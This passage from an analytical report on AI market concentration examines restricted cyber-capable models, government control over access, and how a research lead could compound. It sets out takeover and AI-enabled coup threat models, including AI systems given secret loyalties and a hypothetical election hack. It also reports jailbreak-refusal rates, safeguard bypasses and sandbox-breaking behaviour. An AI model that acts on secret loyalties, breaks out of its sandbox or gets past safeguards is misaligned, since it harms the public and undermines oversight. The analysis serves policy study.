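Cen and colleagues ran automated searches for public documents about 36 model developers and their deals. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as supply, investment and collaboration, from more than 13,000 documents. A company's share is the fraction of relationships that involve it. For company-to-company relationships concerning AI models, the index is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual scale from 0 to 10,000.

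The value is so low partly because the count covers 1,204 companies, including customers and investors as well as sellers. That group is not a market under merger law. Deal size also doesn't affect the count. Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts once for each month in which documents report it, as would a far smaller investment. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would raise the index.

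They acknowledge that their searches miss confidential deals and best cover the companies closest to large developers. The extraction seems fairly reliable. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full, and four of the other five had sources they could no longer check.

The best-connected tenth of the companies hold about 85% of the relationships in this part of the network. The HHI is still low because that tenth consists of 120 companies out of 1,204. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising across the whole network, and the share of the top tenth has trended upward. But they also report an upward trend in the reciprocal of the HHI, which means that concentration has fallen by that measure.

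### Which figure answers which question

A merger reviewer would start with an index of companies, because mergers happen between companies. The reviewer would want each company's share of revenue within a relevant market, and an agency can demand sales records that researchers cannot get. Among the published figures, the usage index comes closest to measuring those shares.

Even then, the choice of unit could decide the case. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic proposed to merge. By OpenRouter's October count of requests, they had 18.5% and 5.5%, so the merger would raise the index by 204 points to 1,830, barely enough for the presumption to apply. By Vercel's July spending figures, Anthropic would trigger the presumption by buying a company with only a 1% share, because the purchase would raise the index by 130 points and Anthropic's own share is already more than twice the 30% limit.

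The country figure is the relevant one for political control, because a government may be able to order several companies on its territory to act together even while they compete for customers. The figure accounts for this possibility, which an index of companies leaves out, but it assumes that every developer will obey its home government.

It is also a poor measure of the power to withhold models. The Chinese models popular on OpenRouter are largely open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. China's government could stop the next release, but it could not easily take back a copy that an American company already runs.

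Neither the usage index nor the country index measures capability. In mid-September, OpenRouter listed the ten models with the highest scores on a widely used set of tests and the ten that had processed the most tokens. No model was on both lists. Claude Fable 5.1, Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-6 Astra had the best scores, while the most-used models included several inexpensive "Flash" versions. Someone who sends millions of routine requests has little reason to pay for the strongest model, so Akimitsu's usage index mostly reflects competition to do routine work cheaply.

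Counting releases by country has a similar weakness. If a country has 16 of 23 frontier models, the count doesn't show whether any of them can do something the other seven can't, or how long other countries would need to catch up. Some research in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* comes closer to measuring this. Epoch estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses. In October it also found that the best open-weight model on its measure of cyber capability scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

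That gap is an estimate of how long others need to catch up, like the three weeks the mountain town would wait for a second machine. Market shares don't measure that time. An unreleased model also adds nothing to a usage index, however capable it is, because it has no outside customers.

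## Two restricted models: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, two American developers each built an AI model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and neither sold that capability to the general public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI announced the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in September. Customers could still choose among models from many competing companies, and the concentration index for usage on OpenRouter was only 1,149 in July. The two cases therefore test whether one firm can hold a decisive capability lead in a market that looks open.

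### Anthropic's choice of recipients

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill with code also makes it good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Because an attacker with the same model could find and exploit the same flaws, Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave defenders a head start through its Project Glasswing programme.

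The programme began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set the price at $125 per million output tokens, five times what it charges for Claude Opus 4.8. But it promised up to $100 million in free credits, so participants could do a lot of work without adding to Anthropic's revenue.

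On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries if they met its security requirements. Many came from industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had room for about 200, or at most about one in a thousand of them.

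The danger of misuse was a good reason to restrict the model, but a restriction requires someone to decide whose software gets checked first. In April, Anthropic made that decision. A water company outside the first group could not get the model by offering more money.

### What the UK's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The model starts by gathering information about a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

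Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulation result is more informative because those exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps in sequence.

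However, the simulated network was an easy target because it had no security staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was still unknown. The model also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

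### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI has its own rules for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, as the framework defines it, in an unreleased model called Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

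- it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Either condition is much harder to meet than finishing AISI's simulation, because the targets must have strong defences. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser could run commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

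This is a strong kind of evidence, but it comes from OpenAI's own assessment. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for building exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that the result might be contaminated, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

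OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its advanced cyber capability to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses such work, though not always. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further safeguards to catch some of the rest, but its power to withhold the capability depends on how well those safeguards work.

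### Why the index does not register a withheld model

An unreleased model has no sales, so it does not affect market shares. OpenAI had identified Astra as possibly Critical by 7 August and still had not released it on 1 September. For at least those 25 days, Astra would not have changed the HHI for the model market.

Selling a restricted model to a few customers barely changes the index either. Suppose six AI companies each sell $1 billion of services a month, which gives an index of 1,667. One of them then earns another $50 million a month by selling fifty organisations access to a model that can break into most networks. Its share rises from 16.7% to 17.4%, the other shares fall slightly, and the index rises by about half a point.

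When a market leader keeps more of its capability for itself, the index can even fall, making the market look more competitive. Suppose the leader has 30% of sales and seven rivals have 10% each, which gives an index of 1,600. The leader then moves half its computing power from paying customers to its own projects, and its sales halve. If the rivals' sales stay the same, the leader's share drops to 17.6% and the index falls to about 1,280.

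Prices don't reveal the restriction either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos. If a Fable user asks for help breaking into a network, even to test it, the safeguards block the request and an older model answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two banks could therefore pay the same price per token, while only one could use the model to look for ways into its own systems.

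The safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, rediscovered 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they suggest that much of the difference between the restricted and public tiers comes from the safeguards.

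### How quickly others caught up

Capability leads might turn into sales quickly enough for the index to reflect them (Section 1). That did not happen with these models because their developers chose not to sell the capability openly. The leads could still have been too short to matter, and on one measure Anthropic's was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by May it had finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same rate as Mythos Preview.

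*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Two equally capable models could easily get three and six successes in ten attempts, so that difference is weak evidence that one is more capable. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence that Anthropic was still ahead.

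In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI matched Mythos on AISI's first simulation much sooner than that, but one matching result doesn't show that its model can do everything Mythos can. No published test shows conclusively how Astra compares with the latest Mythos. Anthropic's November results include scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a cyber benchmark and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but each laboratory ran different tasks, so the scores don't show which laboratory leads.

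Turnover is also fast on broader measures. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index, and 17 models took first place on it between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, but no later model has led for 100 days.

These figures understate how long one company can stay ahead, because a company's leading model can be overtaken by its own next one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days. It took the lead again with o3 in April 2025 and kept it with o3-pro and GPT-5 until at least October. For political control, how long a firm leads matters more than how long any one of its models does, since the same people decide who gets access to each model.

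Some other leads on the index are too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty around each score covered roughly ten points. A composite index could also miss a lead in hacking alone. Because Epoch starts counting when a developer releases a model, it leaves out any time when only the developer could use it.

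Open-weight models, which anyone can run, take longer to catch up. Epoch AI calculated that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six months if the open model had to surpass the closed model's score rather than match it. Epoch warns that both estimates may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and developers do not always release their strongest closed models. Governments that want a domestic alternative to American models may have to wait even longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

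How long it takes to find a substitute therefore depends on who needs it. OpenAI could match Mythos Preview on one test within weeks, but by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting their strongest cyber capabilities. An organisation that passed neither company's vetting had to rely on weaker public versions or wait for an open-weight model, which might take half a year. Competition between the two companies shortens each one's lead but doesn't necessarily shorten that wait.

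### What a holder could do in a few weeks

Within about eight weeks of the April announcement, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Some of that increase may have come from models other than Mythos, which were improving at the same time.

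Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. This affects how much a short lead matters, because a flaw stays useful to an attacker until someone fixes it. A company that spent seven weeks collecting unknown flaws could keep using them after a rival had built an equally good model. To stop this, the rival would have to find the same flaws, report them to the people responsible for the software and wait for everyone to install the repairs.

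In a hypothetical misuse, someone with access to an unreleased model breaks into the email of an opposition party's regional offices seven weeks before an election. The offices' networks are small and poorly defended, and AISI's results suggest that Mythos Preview could do this once it had a foothold. The intruder copies private messages, learns the party's plans and publishes whatever is most damaging. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in the eighth week, the election is already over.

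Such a lead might not be enough to take political control. National agencies and large banks have the defences that AISI's simulation lacked, and an attack on them might fail or give the attacker away. Stolen messages can sway an election, but having them doesn't give a company control of an army or a court. The company's own staff might refuse to take part, or might report the plan. There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI has used these models for political ends, and both companies delayed or limited sales that could have earned them money.

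The lead in April was still enough to decide who could repair their software first. Nobody else could offer that head start at the time, and a rival's model a few weeks later came too late to provide it. Whether a lead this long could decide anything larger depends on how good the target's defences are, and Astra's results against hardened systems make relying on those defences less reassuring than it was in April.

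### Whether a government can overrule the developer

The developers did not make all the important decisions about access in 2026, as a list of those decisions shows. The list includes decisions about Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Access to Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
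| By 1 May | No access for about 70 more companies | The White House |
| 2 June | Access for about 150 more organisations | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| 12 June | No access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for foreign nationals | The US government |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 only for a small set of approved customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 30 June | End of the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The Commerce Department |
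| 1 September | Astra's advanced cyber capability only for a small group of testers | OpenAI |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 for organisations that pass vetting | Anthropic |

The June order is the clearest evidence that a government can overrule the firm. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Despite its objections, it complied by switching off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed that the government was reacting to a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a bypass.

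Anthropic's size gave it little protection. The company had recently filed for a stock market listing and was valued at more than $900 billion (Fortune, 2026), yet its executives had to negotiate with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to get its products back on sale. The restrictions lasted 18 days. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

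The order was a strong check on sales but a weaker one on use inside the company. Anthropic said the order covered foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. By those terms, an American employee could have kept using both models while hundreds of millions of customers could not. Cutting off customers would not stop someone inside a developer from misusing an unreleased model, so officials would need to know what the staff were doing with it.

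Officials sometimes know about a model before its release. Anthropic worked with the US government and AISI to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and OpenAI published its doubts about Astra the day after forming them. But those tests mainly cover what outsiders could do with a model. A government that relies on a developer's announcement will learn of a capability only when the developer is ready to disclose it.

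Some governments also have more power to overrule than others. The UK government could test Mythos Preview, but it had no authority to restore access for British users when Washington's order cut them off. American officials wanted the capability for themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that on 17 April the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was already using the model by the time the White House turned down Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

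Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to rest on a transparent process set out in law. In 2026, officials instead used an export-control letter, a refusal and a request, and companies had to work out case by case what would satisfy them. Such a system can stop a developer from misusing its position, but it also lets officials decide who gets a capability without having to justify the decision in public.

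On 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2 through a version of Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

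## Six invented laboratories: a growing lead at constant market shares

OpenAI matched Anthropic on the AI Security Institute's simulated attack within weeks. Rivals might take longer to catch up if the leading developer used its AI to build its next model sooner, since each new model could then speed up work on the next. A calculation for a simple invented market can show how far such a lead could grow while market shares stay constant.

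### From three months to fifteen

Six laboratories hold 22%, 18%, 18%, 15%, 14% and 13% of AI sales. Their concentration index is:

22² + 18² + 18² + 15² + 14² + 13² = 1,722

That is below the 1,800 line. The laboratories are also close in capability, measured here by how long a task their best systems can complete, in the hours a skilled person would need. This length doubles every four months. The largest laboratory is three months ahead of the other five, which are level with one another. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling, so the leader's system can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(3/4)). If the rivals' systems can complete a 10-hour task, the leader's can complete one of about 17 hours.

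The leader then uses its AI for its own research and progresses twice as fast for a year, while its rivals continue at the old pace. It makes 24 months of progress in 12, so its lead grows by a year to 15 months, and the ratio becomes 2^(15/4), or about 13. The rivals' systems can now complete a task that takes 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, while the leader's can complete one that takes about 1,080 hours, or roughly six months.

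The result depends on how much faster the leader moves than its rivals. If the leader works at s times the old pace and its rivals at r times, then after a year:

lead in months = 3 + 12 × (s − r)

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead/4)

| Leader's pace | Rivals' pace | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
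| 2 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Rivals copy the leader's methods and hold the lead at four months | 4 | 2 |

The concentration index is 1,722 in every row. It would also be 1,722 if the laboratory with 13% of sales held the lead.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The case rests on these assumptions:

- **Task length doubles every four months.** This is slightly cautious. According to Portfolio's *Az Anthropic már tőzsdei kockázatként ír arról* (2026), a Hungarian news report on Anthropic's figures, the company's models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour ones two years later. That implies a doubling about every 3.2 months. With a seven-month doubling time, a 15-month lead would give a ratio of only 4.4.
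- **Faster research lengthens tasks in proportion.** A laboratory that works twice as fast also doubles its task length twice as often.
- **The speed-up starts at once and lasts exactly a year.** A real one would probably build up gradually.
- **The leader starts three months ahead.** Leads this short were common in 2026.
- **Rivals neither speed up nor copy.** The last three rows of the table relax this assumption, and the lead shrinks in each of them.
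- **Nobody merges, and market shares stay the same.**

The leader's market share could stay constant even though a much better system should win it customers. The leader may keep its best system for its own research, or it may lack the computing power to serve more customers, in which case its share depends on how many chips it has. Customers who only want cheap routine work also have little reason to switch.

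If the leader does sell its best system, the index will rise. It would reach about 3,000 if the leader's share grew to 50% and the others shrank in proportion, but the leader would need only about 26.5% of sales to push it above 1,800. A company could gain those few points just by cutting its prices, so an observer couldn't conclude from an index of 1,801 that anyone had a decisive lead. The sales would also come after the leader had built up its advantage.

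### Why no merger screen would run

The leader in this case acquires no other company. It uses its own researchers, chips and models, so there is no deal to notify and the structural presumption does not apply. Its 22% market share is also far below the level at which courts usually find monopoly power.

The screen would flag the rivals if they tried to catch up by merging. Suppose the two laboratories with 18% each merged to pool their researchers and computing power. The index would rise by 648 points to 2,370 and the merged firm would have 36% of sales, so the deal would meet both conditions for the presumption. Even a merger between the two smallest would raise the index by 364 points to 2,086.

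The agencies might have good reasons to stop such a merger, since customers would have fewer suppliers and might pay more. The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but they would have to prove in court that only a larger laboratory could compete with the leader, while the leader would not have to justify its growth.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how an AI lead could become political power in *Superintelligence* (2014). His term is decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom argued that the faster AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the less likely two projects are to make the transition at the same time. If the transition is fast, a project six months ahead might finish it before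 its nearest rival had properly begun.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses historical analogies to argue that one project could pull far ahead even without a sudden jump. He was replying to the many people who doubt that a project could gain such a lead because they expect AI to improve gradually. The leader in the invented market pulls ahead without making any breakthrough that its rivals couldn't make later. Its system improves through the same doublings as theirs, but it goes through six in a year while they go through three.

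Kokotajlo also set out the opposing view that technology spreads through trade and theft, and that weaker parties can form a coalition against a leader. Trade or theft could put the six laboratories in the bottom row of the table, where the lead never exceeds four months. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a later report that builds on Bostrom's concept, examines whether an early lead compounds or erodes. It notes that many people saw a sign of convergence in January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost, but argues that similar capabilities need not lead to similar economic outcomes.

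The dispute depends on whether knowledge leaks to rivals faster than the leader can add to it. A rival can learn from published research, recruit staff, or train its own model on a public model's answers. The last method doesn't work on a system that only the leader's employees can use, but the other two still do, and an engineer who changes jobs can take the most important ideas along.

World domination is also a far higher bar than political control, for which a group might only need to take over one government.

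### How a small group could use the lead

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power in one country. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Forethought's summary of the report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and says that one could happen even in an established democracy.

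They identify three dangers. The first is an AI workforce that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. Seizing power normally requires help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and a loyal AI workforce would make it matter less if they refused. The second is that someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that other users could not easily detect. The third is that a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup.

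The growing lead affects exclusive access most directly. Suppose planning an attack on a country's communications would take a skilled person three months. After the fast year, the five rivals' systems can handle tasks of up to two weeks and the leader's can handle tasks of up to six months, so only the leader's system could plan the attack. A defender who buys from all five rivals still can't get a system that does the same work. If the attack would take only one week to plan, every laboratory's system could plan it, and the lead would be less important.

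Neither of the other two dangers requires a lead. The laboratory with 13% of sales could supply a ministry with a system that secretly favours the laboratory's chief executive. The index wouldn't detect that either, although it is more relevant to one of the remedies. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A low index suggests that several suppliers exist, but it doesn't show whether they can all do the critical job.

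The argument requires AI that surpasses human experts in several fields at once, and the ability to complete longer software tasks is weak evidence of that. A system could write six months' worth of code and still be poor at persuading a general. Carrying out an attack, unlike planning one, may also require equipment, money and people in the right places. If the capability is real, though, 15 months is long enough to include a national election and much of its aftermath.

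### Anthropic's changing assessment

The case assumes that AI can double the pace of AI research. Anthropic uses the same figure in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

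In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, because progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. That judgement lasted about three months. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report estimated that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by then.

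METR also checked the August judgement. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR used Anthropic's private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

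Anthropic then changed its position. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report on the company's stock market filings, says that Anthropic warned in the 2 November version that the threshold might be near, and treated it as reached in the 10 November version. Rodriguez says the company based this partly on what it expected from its next models. The filing is therefore weaker evidence of a sustained doubling than a measurement would be. Anthropic also doesn't claim in it that Claude can develop its successor alone. The UK institute AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

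### How solid the estimate is

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, but by a different argument. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that this jump should not be mistaken for a faster trend. At 1.4 times the old pace, the invented leader's lead grows to 7.8 months and its ratio to 3.9. At 1.1 times, the lead is 4.2 months and the ratio 2.1.

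Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR says this evidence made it more confident in the result, but readers can't check that. The public evidence is also mostly about tasks with clear answers, such as coding problems, and work without clear answers may not have sped up as much.

Both sides may be biased. The Austrian news report *KI entwickelt sich bald selbst, warnt Anthropic*, published by Heute, points out that a company about to sell shares benefits from making its technology seem powerful. METR has no such stake, but it depended on the data Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests.

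Even without the redacted material, outsiders would have struggled to see the change. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest that capability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual rate. That account no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

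Measures of employees' output are much higher than 1.9 and easy to misread. In June, Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In its stock market filing, Anthropic reported a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, according to Portfolio. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

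Cotra's calculation shows how workers could be 10 or 12 times as productive while models improve only twice as fast:

1. Capability depends on computing power as well as better algorithms. If growth in computing power is unchanged, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must become 2² to 3², or four to nine, times as productive.
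3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, so the required gain rises over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about ten.

Her result is close to the employees' estimate of 12, but both figures are rough. The employees' claim is therefore compatible with METR's finding, but the agreement doesn't confirm either.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. Published in September, their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. The condition uses elasticities, which measure how many per cent one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Let a be the effect of existing efficiency on the flow of new improvements, b the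 effect of AI capability on that flow, and c the effect of efficiency on capability. Progress accelerates by itself if:

a + b × c > 1

The first term, a, is usually below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The product b × c is the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose a is 0.4 and both b and c are 0.6. The total is 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76, which is below 1, so progress would slow if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

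Using public data, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop becomes self-sustaining if a one-unit rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the gain since the launch of coding agents at 9%, or about 60% of the strength needed. They said that the loop had been getting stronger and that they could not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

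This does not contradict METR's finding, because a loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. With the invented values above, the loop also has 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, since b × c is 0.36 and the condition requires 0.6. If hiring and new chips increase the flow of improvements by 6% a year, efficiency growth settles at 6/(1 − 0.4), or 10% a year, without the loop and at 6/(1 − 0.76), or 25% a year, with it. Progress is 2.5 times as fast and stays that way for as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. The leading laboratory in the invented market doesn't need a self-sustaining loop, because it needs only one fast year.

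The model also shows how a speed-up could fade. Suppose training an AI system takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI helps improve only the second. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, because the first step now uses nearly all the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view several times and was not confident.

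A speed-up could also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that affect the economy, and they suggest that progress may be fastest on tasks that are easy to verify. Of the skills in the account of AI-enabled coups, cyber offence seems to fit best, because an intruder can tell whether a break-in worked. Persuasion and strategic planning are much harder to check, so a laboratory could gain 15 months on its rivals in hacking and far less in those skills.

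### Whether rivals speed up too

The evidence that Anthropic has accelerated is stronger than the evidence that its lead has grown. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, and the speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR's explanation was that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, its faster progress made the market more equal.

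Other laboratories also say that AI is helping them. The Random Archivist's *2027*, an anonymous newsletter and so a weak source, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also reports that OpenAI gave a new model its "High" rating for self-improvement in November. If every laboratory gains equally, the leader in the invented market stays three months ahead and the ratio stays at 1.7, however fast they all move.

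Competition makes it hard for any laboratory to hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it lets AI do more of the work of developing its models. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

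Secrecy could still allow one laboratory to pull ahead. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable safety argument, and the redactions also protect the company's lead.

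Merger law did not bring any of this to light. The public learned of it because Anthropic invited METR in and because a company that sells shares must tell investors about its risks. Neither route guarantees an early warning. Heute reports that, in the same prospectus, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed some large jumps in capability only after they happened.

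## Deals that leave the index unchanged: SpaceX, xAI and Nvidia

The leading laboratory in the hypothetical market gained its lead without buying another company. A company can also gain power by buying businesses outside its own market, which doesn't change the concentration index.

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares of a market, so the rise is zero if either share is zero. Suppose a company with 60% of rocket launches buys an AI developer with 5% of model sales, and neither sells the other's product. The index rises by 2 × 60 × 0 = 0 in launches and 2 × 0 × 5 = 0 in AI models. Neither structural presumption applies, because both require a rise of more than 100 points. Officials couldn't justify treating launches and AI models as one market, because customers wouldn't switch from launches to AI models if launch prices rose by 5%.

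If the contractor with the mountain town's only avalanche machine bought the local newspaper, the index would stay at 1,667 for road work and would not change for newspapers. But the contractor would then decide both when the pass opens and what the newspaper prints about the price.

### SpaceX and xAI

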